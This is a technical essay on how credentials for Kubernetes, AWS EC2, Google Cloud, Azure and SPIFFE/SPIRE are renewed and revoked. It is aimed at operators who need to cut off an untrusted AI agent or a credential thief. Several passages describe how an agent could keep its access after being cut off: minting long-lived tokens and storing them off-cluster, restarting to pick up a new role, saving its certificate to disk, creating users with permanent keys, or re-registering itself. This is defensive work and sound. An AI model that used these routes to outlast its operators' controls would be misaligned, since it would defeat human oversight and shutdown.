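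Deleting a service account blocks token renewal only while the account is missing. To revoke a short-lived token early, the Kubernetes documentation recommends deleting the account and creating it again. The new account has a different UID, which invalidates every token issued for the old one, including stolen copies. But the pod refers to the account by name, so the kubelet's next renewal should succeed, and the program would be without access for at most about 48 minutes. If the deleted account is the one called "default", Kubernetes re-creates it automatically.

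Removing a service account's permissions leaves its tokens valid. The API server still authenticates the program but allows it only the few actions open to every service account, such as reading the public keys used to verify tokens. Someone who stole the token loses the same permissions, because both present the same identity. The change doesn't affect an outside service that sets its own permissions for the account, so the program can keep using that service indefinitely with renewed tokens.

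These last two actions affect every pod that uses the account, so cutting off an agent that shares the "default" account also cuts off the other programs using it. An operator can choose a pod's account only when creating the pod, so it is much easier to give the agent its own account from the start than to separate it later. If the agent doesn't need the API server, the operator can run it without a mounted token by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false before creating the pod.

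### Tokens that outlive the pod

The table covers only tokens that the kubelet requested. The API server requires those tokens to name a pod. Other callers can request a token that names no pod, and deleting a pod has no effect on such a token.

An agent that is allowed to create tokens could therefore request one for its own account and store it outside the cluster. Scaling the agent to zero would end the program but leave the token working. For OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, the feature request *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration* gives the default maximum token lifetime as 2^32 seconds, or about 136 years. It also notes that administrators can't track these tokens because the cluster doesn't store them. Deleting the service account invalidates its tokens at the API server, even those the operator doesn't know about.

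Kubernetes also still supports tokens that never expire, which it stores in Secrets (objects for sensitive data). Before version 1.24, it automatically created one of these tokens for every service account. Kubernetes' *KEP-2799* (2021) proposed ending this and cleaning up the leftover tokens. By default, the API server now rejects a leftover token after a year without use, and Kubernetes deletes it after another year without use. The cleanup doesn't cover tokens that someone created by hand or that a program still uses.

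A token in a Secret is at least easy to revoke, since deleting the Secret invalidates it. Callers can make an expiring token revocable in the same way by naming a Secret instead of a pod when they request it. An operator who has to give a token to a program outside the cluster can then cancel that token at the API server without deleting the service account.

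## Cloud virtual machine credentials: renewal and what ends it

Deleting a Kubernetes pod invalidates its token because the API server, which issued the token, also checks whether the pod still exists. Amazon's cloud splits this work among several services, and a change in one can take hours to reach the others. An operator can remove a role from a virtual machine, see the change on screen within seconds, and find a program on that machine still using the old role nearly an hour later.

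### How a program on an EC2 machine gets credentials

EC2 is Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. An operator gives a machine permissions by attaching a role, which is an identity with its own permissions in IAM, AWS's permission system. Programs on the machine then get credentials for that role from the instance metadata service, which the Capital One intruder reached through a firewall. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* shows the exchange:

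1. The program asks the metadata service for a session token, which only gives access to the metadata service itself.
2. It sends that token with a second request, which names the role.
3. The service replies with an access key ID, a secret key, another session token and an expiry time.

The program signs its requests to AWS with the secret key, so the key never crosses the network. Someone who copies the whole reply in step 3 can sign requests from anywhere until the credentials expire.

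An older version of the metadata service, which some machines still allow, skips the first step and answers any plain request. An incident-response guide from AWS describes an intruder who exploited this in September 2025, using a flaw in a web application to send requests through the machine and read its credentials. The intruder tried to create a new user called "adm1n", which the role did not permit, and six minutes later used the same credentials to sign in to AWS's web console. The last event in the guide's timeline, a request to one of Amazon's AI models, came 92 minutes after the first. According to AWS, the newer version would have blocked the theft, because an intruder can't make the request in step 1 through a basic flaw of this kind. The program on the machine can make it easily, so the newer version does not limit the program's own access.

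EC2 credentials last six hours, according to *Avoid extending IMDS credentials expiry unconditionally*, a change by ysaito1001 to one of Amazon's client libraries. AWS makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. The average stolen copy therefore lasts about three hours, twice as long as the intruder in AWS's example needed.

Programmers rarely write the renewal loop, because AWS's client libraries include it. AWS's library for Python keeps the credentials in memory and doesn't contact the metadata service until 15 minutes before they expire. From then on, one part of the program fetches replacements while the others keep using the old ones. If fewer than 10 minutes remain, every part that needs credentials waits for the new ones.

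The machine's side therefore holds two copies of the credentials, one in the metadata service and one in the program's memory. When an operator changes the role in IAM, neither copy is updated immediately.

### Four attempts to lock out a thief

*Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things* (Mogull, 2023) describes four ways to respond when a thief has copied a machine's credentials. Mogull wanted to lock out the thief and keep the legitimate program running. Someone who wants to stop an AI agent has nearly the opposite aim, but Mogull's tests are just as useful for that because they show how each measure affects whoever holds the credentials.

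Will Bengtson wrote the test program, which ran on an EC2 machine, tried to reach a storage folder in S3 (Amazon's file-storage service) and reported whether its credentials still worked. Mogull and Bengtson had used the exercise in a training course for about two years. The table is for the case where the thief has one copy of the credentials and no way to get newer ones.

| Measure | Thief | Program on the machine |
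|---|---|---|
| Deny everything to the role | Locked out | Loses access until someone removes the denial |
| Revoke sessions issued before now | Locked out | Loses access until it gets credentials issued after the cut-off |
| Attach a new role and deny the old one | Locked out | Loses access until it asks the metadata service again |
| Accept the role's requests only from the private network | Locked out, unless the thief is also on that network | Keeps working |

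The operator's fastest option is to add a policy to the role that denies every action. This broke the test program immediately. It works on credentials that AWS has already issued because AWS checks permissions at every request, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, though a change may take a few minutes to take effect. The metadata service can keep supplying fresh credentials, but AWS refuses requests made with them too because they belong to the same role.

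An explicit denial blocks more than deleting the role's permissions does. A storage folder can have its own policy that grants the role access, and a program can still use that access after the role's permissions are deleted. A denial attached to the role overrides the folder's grant.

A denial on the role also affects every other machine that uses it. An operator can limit the denial to one machine, because AWS policies can deny a single named session of a role. In the logs of the September 2025 intrusion, the session name is the machine's ID. When the machine renews its credentials, the new session should have the same name, so the denial would still apply. It would not cover a program that had already used its credentials to assume the role again under a different session name, but AWS allows that only if the role's settings explicitly permit the role to assume itself.

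A button in the AWS console denies access to all of a role's sessions that began before the operator pressed it. It is meant to disable the thief's copy while the program gets new credentials and continues, but in the test the program failed too. The metadata service is separate from IAM and replaces credentials only when they approach expiry, so it kept supplying the revoked ones. Restarting the program would not have helped, because it would have received the same credentials.

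Mogull next attached a new role to the machine and denied all permissions to the old one. This time the metadata service had usable credentials, but the program did not request them. Its library had the old role's credentials in memory and would not fetch new ones until 15 minutes before the old ones expired. By default, that wait can last almost six hours.

A program can recover sooner if its developers wrote it to fetch new credentials after a refused request, but Mogull thinks few do this. An AI agent that can run commands may recover even if its developers didn't plan for it. It could read the error, restart its own process or query the metadata service, and continue with whatever permissions the new role has. An operator who changes the role to restrict an agent should therefore assume that the agent has the new role's permissions as soon as the role changes, even if its requests are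 failing.

In the last test, Mogull connected the machine's private network directly to S3 through an AWS VPC endpoint. Requests sent through the endpoint include a record of the network they came from. A policy on the role denied any request from outside the machine's network. This blocked the thief without interrupting the program's access.

Of the four, this is the best protection against theft, but it doesn't help anyone stop a running program. A thief who controls another machine on the same network can still use the copied credentials. Every AWS service the program uses also needs a suitable endpoint, which adds cost. Mogull warns that a company will break its own software if it applies the rule everywhere before those endpoints exist.

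### Removing the role from the machine

An operator may not be able to take away a machine's access by detaching its role. AWS links a role to a machine through an object called an instance profile. Andre Rall of the security company Uptycs removed the role from the profile while leaving the profile attached to the machine, and found that the machine could still use the role. Mogull discusses the finding, and Uptycs' *Exploring AWS IAM role & instance profile quirks* reports the experiments in full.

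Rall attached a role that could write files to S3 and create new users, then removed it from the profile. Programs on the machine could still do both. The metadata service kept returning the same credentials, which were valid for up to six hours, and AWS kept accepting them because the role still existed and had its permissions.

Two further experiments show that the console can be misleading. In one, Rall replaced one role with another in the same profile. The console showed the new role within seconds, but the machine kept using the old role's credentials for another 54 minutes. In the other, the old credentials were still on the machine after Rall replaced the role and rebooted.

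Uptycs lists four actions that do force the metadata service to change what it supplies:

- deleting the role;
- revoking the role's sessions with a cut-off that covers more than six hours;
- stopping the machine and starting it again, which is different from rebooting it;
- attaching a new instance profile with a new role.

The delay matters more when the role has wide permissions. A program that can create users, as Rall's could, has up to six hours after losing its role to create one with a permanent key. That user would have its own permissions, which a later denial on the role would not affect.

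Removing the role from the profile stops renewal, and Mogull points out that revocation then works properly. The operator detaches the role and then revokes its sessions. AWS refuses the current credentials, and the metadata service can't get replacements because the profile no longer contains a role. The order matters because, if the operator revokes first, the metadata service could fetch a new session just before the role is removed, and that session would last six hours. Changes take time to spread, so it is sensible to revoke again a few minutes later.

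These results may be out of date, as nobody appears to have published a repeat of Mogull's four tests since 2023, but there is some reason to think they still hold. AWS told Uptycs that what Rall saw was expected behaviour, so it probably hasn't tried to fix it. AWS's documentation still describes revocation as a policy based on issue time, and its Python library still has the 15-minute rule that defeated the role change. An operator who depends on these results can repeat the tests on a spare machine in an afternoon, except those that require a six-hour wait.

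### Why revoked programs come back

According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button in Mogull's second test attaches a policy named AWSRevokeOlderSessions to the role, without cancelling any credentials. The policy denies every action to credentials issued before a stated time. The console sets that time about 30 seconds in the future, to catch sessions that begin while the policy is still spreading through AWS's systems. Sessions that begin after that time are unaffected.

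Suppose the metadata service gets credentials at 09:00 that let a machine act under its role until 15:00. A thief copies them at 10:00, and the operator revokes the role's sessions at 11:00.

| Time | Program on the machine | Thief's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Works | Works |
| 11:00 | AWS starts to refuse its requests | AWS starts to refuse its requests |
| 14:45 | Its library starts asking for new credentials | Refused |
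| By about 14:55 | New credentials are available, issued after the cut-off, and its access returns | Refused |
| 15:00 | Works | Expired |

The revocation permanently ends the thief's access, but it only interrupts the program for just under four hours, after which the program regains all its previous access without anyone deciding to restore it. The length of the interruption depends on when the operator acts. It would have been nearly six hours at 09:01 and perhaps ten minutes at 14:40. An operator who checks the program at noon will see only refused requests and may reasonably conclude that the agent has lost its access.

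The program can also come back sooner if someone stops and starts the machine to try to clear the errors, because the machine then gets a new session that the policy does not cover. Software that automatically replaces unhealthy machines would have the same effect, much as a Kubernetes controller replaces a deleted pod.

AWS designed the feature with people in mind. Its example is an employee who signs in to the console for a 12-hour session and accidentally exposes the credentials. After a revocation, "valid users" have to authenticate again, which a thief presumably can't do. A program on an EC2 machine can get another session without that step, because it needs only the machine's role. So can anything else that runs on the machine, including an agent that the operator no longer trusts or an intruder who has broken in.

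AWS accepts any date as the cut-off, so an operator can write the same policy by hand to impose a longer ban. A date one week ahead denies every session that begins during that week. The policy then works like one that denies everything, except that it does not apply to sessions that begin after the week ends. A plain denial is easier for the next person to understand.

Removing the policy too early also restores access, because the policy blocks the credentials without changing them, and any that have not yet expired will work again. AWS advises leaving such a policy in place for 36 hours after applying it to a compromised user, because that is the longest lifetime it allows for any temporary credentials. Six hours would be enough for credentials that came only from an EC2 machine.

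Revoking a role's sessions does not end any session the program has obtained by using that role to assume a second one, which AWS calls role chaining. The revocation policy is attached to the first role, and AWS checks the second session against the second role's permissions. The operator has to find out which other roles the program could assume and revoke their sessions too.

### Using credentials after they expire

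If the metadata service doesn't supply new credentials in time, several of AWS's client libraries are designed to keep using the expired ones.

The purpose is what engineers call static stability. The design document *RFC: Providing fallback credentials on external timeout*, from smithy-rs (the tools behind AWS's Rust library), defines this as the "continued availability of a service in the face of impaired dependencies". Without it, thousands of otherwise healthy programs would fail within hours if the system that issues credentials broke down. The document therefore requires a library that has already supplied credentials to keep supplying them when an attempt to get new ones times out.

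If the metadata service returns credentials that have already expired, version 1.8.8 of AWS's Rust library changes the expiry time in its own records to a random time 10 to 15 minutes ahead. It logs a warning and tries again as that time approaches. The randomness keeps many machines from retrying at once. If the metadata service returns an error or doesn't respond, the library uses the last credentials it received. According to a comment in the code, no failure to retrieve credentials may prevent the use of existing ones.

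Other libraries differ in the details:

- In the Python library, *utils.py* moves the recorded expiry 17 to 25 minutes ahead. It does this when the credentials are merely close to expiring, so that the library waits a few minutes and asks again. If it gets no credentials at all from the metadata service, the Python library raises an error, where the Rust one would carry on with the old ones.
- AWS's Ruby library continues with the old credentials and waits five to six minutes before it tries again.
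- The Go library has a function, described in AWS's *ec2rolecreds*, that extends the recorded expiry after a failed renewal.

All of this happens inside the program, where the recorded expiry time determines when the library tries to fetch new credentials and whether it sends a request. It doesn't affect the verifier, which has its own information about when the credentials expire. In *Add static stability support to IMDS credentials provider*, ysaito1001 explains that the change is meant to make the library send requests even after the recorded expiry time and leave the receiving service to determine whether they are valid.

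An early version of the Rust library extended the recorded expiry of all credentials, including fresh ones, by up to 25 minutes, without changing when they really expired. This usually caused no trouble with six-hour credentials. But some people used other tools that supplied credentials with much shorter lifetimes, and the library could then treat expired credentials as valid. The developers fixed this by applying the extension only after the real expiry time.

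In normal operation, AWS's services refuse expired credentials. An AWS support page on expired tokens shows Amazon's message-queue service replying with a 403 status and the code "ExpiredToken". Roy-Gal-Git (2025), in *Aws::CloudWatch::Client doesn't automatically refresh credentials*, describes a program that got the same error from CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. The component that reported measurements somehow failed to renew its credentials, and CloudWatch repeatedly refused its requests until someone restarted the process.

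An outage of the credential system may be different. AWS's *Class: AWS.EC2MetadataCredentials*, the reference page for an older JavaScript library, says that the metadata service extends the expiry of existing credentials during an AWS outage. That would make little sense unless AWS's other services accepted the credentials past their original expiry, but neither this page nor the Rust design document guarantees that they do. If they do, the extension would presumably also help a thief with a copy of the credentials, since the thief and the program sign their requests with the same key.

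Suppose an operator detaches the role, and the last credentials expire six hours later. A program that uses the Rust library keeps running and sending requests with the expired credentials, which AWS rejects. It also periodically checks the metadata service for new ones. If someone later attaches a role to the machine, perhaps for an unrelated job, the program gets the new credentials and resumes its work.

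The log messages can confuse an operator. The Rust library's warning gives the cause as "a credential service availability issue" and mentions an extension, which sounds as if the program had been given more time. An operator should check AWS's own record of the requests to see whether they succeeded.

An expired credential also does not stop the rest of the program. In the case Roy-Gal-Git reported, the measurements stopped arriving, which set off an alarm, but the application otherwise worked as usual and kept using other AWS services. An agent in the same position could still use the network, the machine's processor and any other credentials it had.

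### Google Cloud and Azure

Google's metadata server works much like Amazon's, but its tokens last one hour. If Google stops issuing tokens for a service account, a program on the machine should run out of valid ones within an hour, compared with up to six hours on EC2.

Nobody can revoke these tokens, so an operator who can't wait an hour should take away the account's permissions, which Google's services check when they receive a request. Disabling the account prevents new tokens, but it is safer to assume that existing ones may keep working until they expire.

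Azure, Microsoft's cloud, gives a virtual machine a managed identity, and programs request tokens for it from a local address on the machine. Azure caches these tokens for up to about 24 hours, and a program that asks again during that time gets the same one, so the wait for access to end can be much longer here. If an operator only disables the identity, a token issued that morning might still work the next day.

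How quickly a permission change takes effect on Azure depends on where the receiving service finds the program's permissions. If the service looks them up at each request, removing them takes effect within minutes, even though the token remains valid. If it relies on information inside the token, such as a list of the identity's groups, the program keeps its old permissions until the token is replaced. An operator can find out which applies by saving a token, removing the permission and trying the saved token every few minutes until the service refuses it.

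## SPIFFE certificates: renewal and what ends it

A cloud metadata service gives a machine's credentials to any program on that machine that requests them. SPIFFE instead gives each program its own identity. SPIRE, its reference implementation, checks which program is making the request before it supplies a certificate.

A SPIFFE identity is a name written like a web address, such as `spiffe://acme.com/billing/payments`, an example from Vega. The first part, `acme.com`, is the trust domain, which might be a company or a single environment such as production. The rest identifies the program. The program proves its identity with either a certificate and its private key or a JSON Web Token.

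SPIRE has a central server, which issues credentials, and a SPIRE agent on each machine, which delivers them to the programs there. (SPIRE agents are ordinary system software, not AI agents.) The server keeps a list of registration entries, each of which pairs an identity with the properties a program must have to receive it. In Vega's example, a program gets the payments identity only if it runs on an Amazon machine in a particular security group, in the "payments" section of a Kubernetes cluster, under the service account "pay-svc", and from one specific container image.

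### From request to renewal

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows a certificate from the server to the program, and the SPIFFE standard for the local connection describes what happens afterwards:

1. The SPIRE agent starts and proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with an identity document that the server checks with AWS. The server gives the SPIRE agent a certificate of its own.
2. The SPIRE agent downloads the registration entries that apply to its machine. For each one, it creates a private key and asks the server to sign a matching certificate. The private key never crosses the network.
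3. A program connects to a socket on the machine and asks for its identity. It needs no password or token to do this.
4. The SPIRE agent asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties.
5. If the properties match an entry, the SPIRE agent sends the program the certificate and private key.
6. The program keeps the connection open. When the certificate is halfway through its lifetime, the SPIRE agent obtains a new key and certificate and sends them over the same connection.

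A program using SPIFFE receives each new certificate automatically, whereas a Kubernetes program has to reread a file to stay up to date. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) describes these credentials as "never provisioned by a human".

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for a certificate, five minutes for a token and 24 hours for the key the server signs them with. Its sample configuration file, however, sets certificates to six hours. If an operator keeps that setting, a thief who copies a certificate and its key can use them for three to six hours, instead of 30 to 60 minutes.

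Operators can also accept less protection against theft in exchange for resilience by setting `availability_target`, the length of time that programs should be able to keep working while the server or the SPIRE agent is down. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, the target must be at least 24 hours, and the agent renews a certificate when its remaining lifetime falls to the target, provided the certificate's full lifetime exceeds the target by at least 12 hours. Otherwise the agent renews at the halfway point as usual, so the setting has no effect on one-hour certificates. It never affects tokens.

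The shortest certificate that can use the setting therefore lasts 36 hours. With a 24-hour target, the SPIRE agent renews it after 12 hours, and a copy stolen at a random moment stays valid for 30 hours on average, compared with 45 minutes under the defaults. If renewal stops, even because an operator deliberately stopped it, the program keeps its access for at least 24 more hours.

### What the check establishes

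*SPIRE Concepts* sums up the SPIRE agent's check as the question "Who is this process?" The agent answers it with facts about how the process was started, such as its user account, location on disk or Kubernetes service account. The standard for the local connection also includes a sample design that confirms, before each new message, that the program is still entitled to an identity. A program that still matches its registration entry gets the next certificate, regardless of how it used the last one.

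SPIRE renews a program's certificate without checking how the program behaves. If an AI agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and starts to delete customer records, it is still the same process, from the same image, under the same service account, so it will have a new certificate within half an hour. One of Vega's stated goals is that every program is "continuously verified for integrity", which an operator could easily misread as meaning that SPIRE watches for bad behaviour. Vega also puts authorization outside the project's scope, so each service that receives a certificate must check for itself what the program is allowed to do.

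The check makes the renewal path harder to abuse. An intruder who breaks into a different program on the machine can reach the socket, but gets that other program's identity or none. This protection depends on how narrowly the operator wrote the entry. If the entry requires only a particular user account, every process under that account matches, including any command that an AI agent runs there. An intruder who controls the registered program will receive its certificates.

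### Deleting the registration entry

To withdraw one program's identity, an operator deletes its registration entry with `spire-server entry delete`. By default, the server reloads its entries and each SPIRE agent checks the server for changes, both every five seconds, so the deletion should reach the agent within about ten seconds.

A deletion can take longer to take effect in two situations. A SPIRE agent that can't reach the server waits longer before each new attempt, and the wait reaches four minutes after roughly ten minutes of failures. Some large deployments use an experimental mode in which the server reads a log of recent changes and reloads the full list of entries only once a day. If the server misses the record of a deletion, it could presumably keep the entry until the next full reload.

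Once the SPIRE agent detects that the entry is gone, it stops supplying the identity. If the program has no other identity, it gets the error "PermissionDenied". Under the standard, the program then "SHOULD cease using" what it already has. In internet standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a program may have reasons to ignore. The private key is already in the program's memory, and the SPIRE agent cannot take it back.

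In the next table, a program receives certificate A at 09:00 and an operator deletes its entry at 09:20.

| Time | Program that discards its certificate | Program that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:20:00 | Works with certificate A | Works with certificate A |
| About 09:20:10 | Receives the refusal and loses access | Receives the refusal and continues |
| 09:30 | Gets no new certificate | Gets no new certificate, continues with A |
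| 10:00 | Has no access | Loses access when A expires |

If the operator had waited until 09:31, the program would already have had certificate B, valid until 10:30. A program that keeps its certificate therefore has 30 to 60 minutes left after a deletion, depending on when the deletion happens.

An operator should plan for what the right-hand column describes even if the program is harmless. The standard's sample client has steps for retrying after an error and exiting after a fatal one, but none for discarding a certificate, so a programmer who follows it may well keep using the old certificate while the client retries. An AI agent that can run commands could also save its certificate and key to disk, because SPIRE's command-line tool has an option for this.

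The services that receive the certificate get no notice of the deletion. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* requires a verifier to check that the certificate passes the standard tests, including those of its signature and dates, that it contains exactly one SPIFFE identity, and that it belongs to a program rather than a signing authority. The verifier does not check with the SPIRE server whether the registration entry still exists. The standard allows for lists of revoked certificates only as an optional field, and the SPIRE server has no command for revoking a single certificate. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID*, which covers a newer type of token, notes that each token has a unique number that could be used to revoke it, but does not specify how verifiers would learn of the revocation.

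An operator who can't wait an hour can revoke the signing authority instead. The operator first prepares and activates a new authority, then revokes the old one. Verifiers receive an updated list of trusted authorities and refuse every certificate the old authority signed. A program whose entry the operator has already deleted can't get a replacement certificate. Any other program that hasn't yet received a certificate from the new authority also loses access, so this is a drastic way to deal with one program. It is usually simpler to have the receiving services refuse that program's identity.

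Tokens expire much sooner than certificates. With the default lifetime, a program that uses only tokens loses access about five minutes after the SPIRE agent learns of the deletion. Vega still recommends certificates wherever possible, because a thief can reuse an intercepted token.

Deleting one entry may not be enough, because a program can match several entries and have several identities, and the operator has to delete all of them. If an entry gives the program administrator rights over the SPIRE server, the program could use them to create another entry for itself before its certificate expires. Deployment software that maintains the entries from a saved configuration may also restore a deleted entry.

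An entry can have its own expiry date, but according to the server reference this is "a data management feature and not a security feature". The server removes expired entries from its database as part of its housekeeping. An operator who needs an AI agent's access to end on time should delete the entry and check that it has gone, rather than rely on the expiry date.

### Evicting or banning a SPIRE agent

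An operator can also act against a whole machine by evicting or banning its SPIRE agent. According to SPIRE's API documentation on pkg.go.dev, an evicted agent can come back by proving its machine's identity again, but a banned one can't until someone lifts the ban.

An evicted SPIRE agent once had to restart before it could return. A modification by sorindumitru, *spire-agent*, lets it prove its identity again without restarting. The stated reason was to avoid periods of unavailability that slow down the programs on the machine. According to NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.10.0*, the change applies only to agents whose method of proving their machine's identity can be reused. In the accompanying test, an agent that identified itself with an existing certificate recovered from eviction on its own, but one that had joined with a single-use token could not. How long an eviction lasts therefore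 depends on the method a machine uses. Operators can use the command `spire-server agent list` to find the agents that can repeat the proof.

A ban lasts, but an operator can undo it by accident. The call that evicts a SPIRE agent also lifts any ban on it, so an operator who bans a machine and then evicts it to be thorough makes it possible for the machine to return.

Banning a machine is the right measure when the machine itself is suspect, because it stops renewal for every program on it. It is a poor way to stop one AI agent, because it also stops renewal for the other programs on the machine and leaves the agent's registration entry in place. If Kubernetes starts a replacement on another machine that the entry covers, the replacement gets a certificate. Programs on the banned machine also keep their current certificates, which verifiers accept until they expire.

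### When the server fails

If the central SPIRE server goes down, renewal ends for every program that depends on it, even though nobody decided to stop any of them. With the default settings, certificates start to expire 30 minutes after the failure, and the last ones expire after an hour. Programs that use tokens can be left without a valid one within five minutes.

| What ends renewal | Who is affected | How access returns |
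|---|---|---|
| Deleting a registration entry | Every program that relied on the entry | Someone creates the entry again |
| Evicting a SPIRE agent | Every program on the machine, but only briefly if the SPIRE agent can repeat its proof of identity | The SPIRE agent proves its machine's identity again |
| Banning a SPIRE agent | Every program on the machine | Someone lifts the ban, or the program starts on another machine |
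| Server outage | Every program that depends on the server | The server comes back |

Switching off the server would be a poor emergency stop for an AI agent. It would take up to an hour to work, and it would cut off the programs that monitor the agent or hold its backups. Once the server was running again, the agent would get a new certificate along with the other programs, because its registration entry would still be in the database.

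Much of the engineering around SPIRE aims to keep outages from interrupting anyone. Operators can run several servers with a shared database, or arrange servers in tiers so that the lower ones keep issuing certificates while the top one is down. According to NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.8.7*, the developers added `availability_target` so that programs could keep working through server or agent downtime. In a later version, described in NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.14.3*, the SPIRE agent can deliver a valid token it already has without waiting for an unresponsive server. Defakto's *Downtime Protection* describes an optional component, for another SPIFFE system, that stores credentials and keeps supplying them to existing programs when the central server is unreachable. Each of these measures also makes switching off a server less likely to stop a running program within the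 hour.

An outage also delays deliberate withdrawal, because a SPIRE agent can't detect that an operator has deleted an entry while the server is unreachable. This hardly matters with one-hour certificates, which expire soon anyway, but with 36-hour certificates and a 24-hour target, a program that the operator wants to cut off can continue for at least a day.

Even a running server can cut programs off. *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* warns that if the server's clock is a day wrong, it will issue certificates that every other program rejects, with error messages that don't mention the clock.

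A long outage can be harder to recover from than a short one. The server regularly replaces its signing keys, so a SPIRE agent that has been out of contact for too long can no longer verify the server. By default, the agent does not try to re-establish trust, and the programs on that machine get no new certificates until someone repairs it by hand. If operators turn on automatic recovery, the agent waits ten minutes after it first fails to verify the server, then checks the server's identity afresh.

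## Making expiry stop a running program by refusing renewal

Deleting a program's registration entry in SPIRE cuts the program off because the server won't sign its next certificate. An operator can use expiry in the same way with other issuers, under three conditions:

- the issuer refuses every renewal from then on;
- every verifier rejects the credential once it has expired;
- the program has no other credential that gives the same access, and no other issuer that would supply one.

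The refusal has to last. An operator who deletes a Kubernetes service account and re-creates it under the same name hasn't refused renewal, because the kubelet's next request succeeds.

The verifier has to enforce expiry because the program may not. Some of AWS's client libraries deliberately keep sending expired credentials, and a program can also miss an expiry by accident. Kleppmann (2016) describes this happening with locks that time out. A program takes a lock before changing some stored data, and then its language runtime pauses it to reclaim unused memory. Such pauses are usually short but have lasted several minutes. If the lock expires during the pause, the program resumes without detecting this and makes the change anyway. The database HBase used to have this bug. Checking the time just before writing doesn't fix the problem, because the pause can fall between the check and the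 write.

The hardest thing to rule out is that the program has other credentials. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as a way to cut off a program only if every use of its access depends on the credential's issuer and the operator also deals with any credentials the program derived from that credential. A program that used its token to create a second token still has the second after the first expires.

### How long the operator waits

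Suppose the issuer starts refusing a time r after the operator decides to act. The program's current credential then has an age a, out of a lifetime L, and verifiers accept credentials for a time c after they expire. The program loses access after

r + (L − a) + c,

which is at most r + L + c. If the program renews after a fraction f of the lifetime, the remaining lifetime is L(1 − f/2) on average, as for a stolen copy.

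The table assumes that the refusal takes ten seconds to reach the issuer, that verifiers allow two minutes for clock differences, and that the program renews each credential after 80% of its lifetime.

| Lifetime | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14 min 10 s | 38 min 10 s | 62 min 10 s |
| 5 minutes | 3 min 10 s | 5 min 10 s | 7 min 10 s |
| 1 minute | 2 min 22 s | 2 min 46 s | 3 min 10 s |

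Once renewal is refused, a shorter lifetime helps an operator stop a program sooner. Cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes shortens the wait by up to 55 minutes. Cutting it further to one minute saves at most four more, and the clock tolerance and the ten seconds remain. Without a refusal, the formula doesn't apply and the wait has no bound.

The time r can be short. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a service that checks AI agents' requests to change cloud systems and creates a credential to carry out each one it accepts. The service polled a revocation service for updates every five seconds. After a revocation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start rejecting every request. Creating a credential for each request avoids the wait for an old one to expire, but the checks and the new credential added 28 milliseconds to each operation on Kubernetes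 and 137 on AWS.

An issuer can lengthen the wait between refusing renewal and expiry by handing out credentials early. *RFC 8739*, by Sheffer, Lopez and colleagues, sets a standard for website certificates that an issuer renews automatically. A company can use such a certificate to let a content delivery network serve its website, and later end the arrangement by telling the issuer to stop renewing. The issuer must then create no more certificates for that order. Stopping renewal is the only way to end the arrangement early, because the standard requires issuers to reject requests to revoke these certificates.

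To protect websites from delays, the issuer must publish the next certificate by the time the current one is halfway through its lifetime. Suppose certificates have a nominal lifetime of four days and the first expires on January 14. The issuer publishes the second on January 11, and it expires on January 18. If the company cancels on January 10, the delivery network can use the site's name for four more days. If the company cancels just after the second certificate appears on January 11, the network can use the name for seven more days.

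Ordinary people's browsers verify these certificates, and the clocks they rely on can be badly wrong. Sheffer and colleagues cite research in which 6.7% of reports of clock-related certificate errors came from computers more than 24 hours behind. A browser on such a computer would accept a certificate for more than a day after it expired.

### Leases

Waiting for a right to expire is an old technique in computing. Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989) studies workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file may read its own copy during that time without contacting the server, and the server must get the workstation's approval before letting anyone change the file.

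When someone wants to install a new version of the file, the server asks every leaseholder to approve. If a workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for its lease to expire and then makes the change. The server doesn't need a reply, because the workstation has no rights left once the ten-second lease ends, whether or not it is still running. An operator who can't reach an AI agent can use expiry in the same way if the issuer has stopped renewing the agent's credentials.

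Gray and Cheriton's server also has to refuse renewals. It grants no new leases on a file while a change to that file is waiting, because otherwise workstations could keep renewing and the change might never happen. For widely shared system files, the server regularly broadcasts a lease extension to all workstations, and it lets a lease expire by leaving the file out of the next broadcast.

A server that crashes and restarts may have lost its record of who holds leases. It only has to store the length of the longest lease it ever grants and wait that long after restarting before it allows changes. An operator can also use waiting when an issuer keeps no record of its tokens. Once the issuer starts refusing renewals, every token it created will expire within the longest lifetime it allows, plus any extra time the verifiers allow.

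Leases and tokens allow for clock errors in opposite ways. If the server grants a lease for a time tₛ, the workstation uses it only for

max(0, tₛ − (m + 2p) − ε),

where m is the time the message takes to travel, p is the time each machine takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for clock error. The workstation gives up its lease early, so the server can safely act as soon as the full term is over. Verifiers of tokens instead accept them a little late, and an operator has to wait out that extra time.

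The larger difference is that a workstation enforces its own lease by no longer reading its local copy. Gray and Cheriton assume that machines may crash or stop communicating but otherwise follow the protocol and have reasonably accurate clocks. That is a poor assumption about an AI agent that an operator no longer trusts, so a verifier must enforce expiry.

With ten-second leases, the server in the study handled only 4.5% more messages in total than it would have with leases that never expired.

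### Who has to act

Most of the issuers described so far keep renewing a program's credentials until someone refuses. An issuer could instead renew them only if someone affirms that the program should continue, so that the program loses access if nobody acts.

| Situation | Renewal continues unless refused | Renewal lapses unless affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator wants to stop the program and can reach the issuer | Access ends within the bound | Access ends within the bound if the issuer also accepts an early refusal |
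| The operator wants to stop it but can't reach the issuer | Access continues | Access ends when the current approval runs out |
| Nobody is paying attention to the program | Access continues | Access ends |
| The program is doing useful work and the approver is on vacation | Access continues | Access ends, and the work stops |

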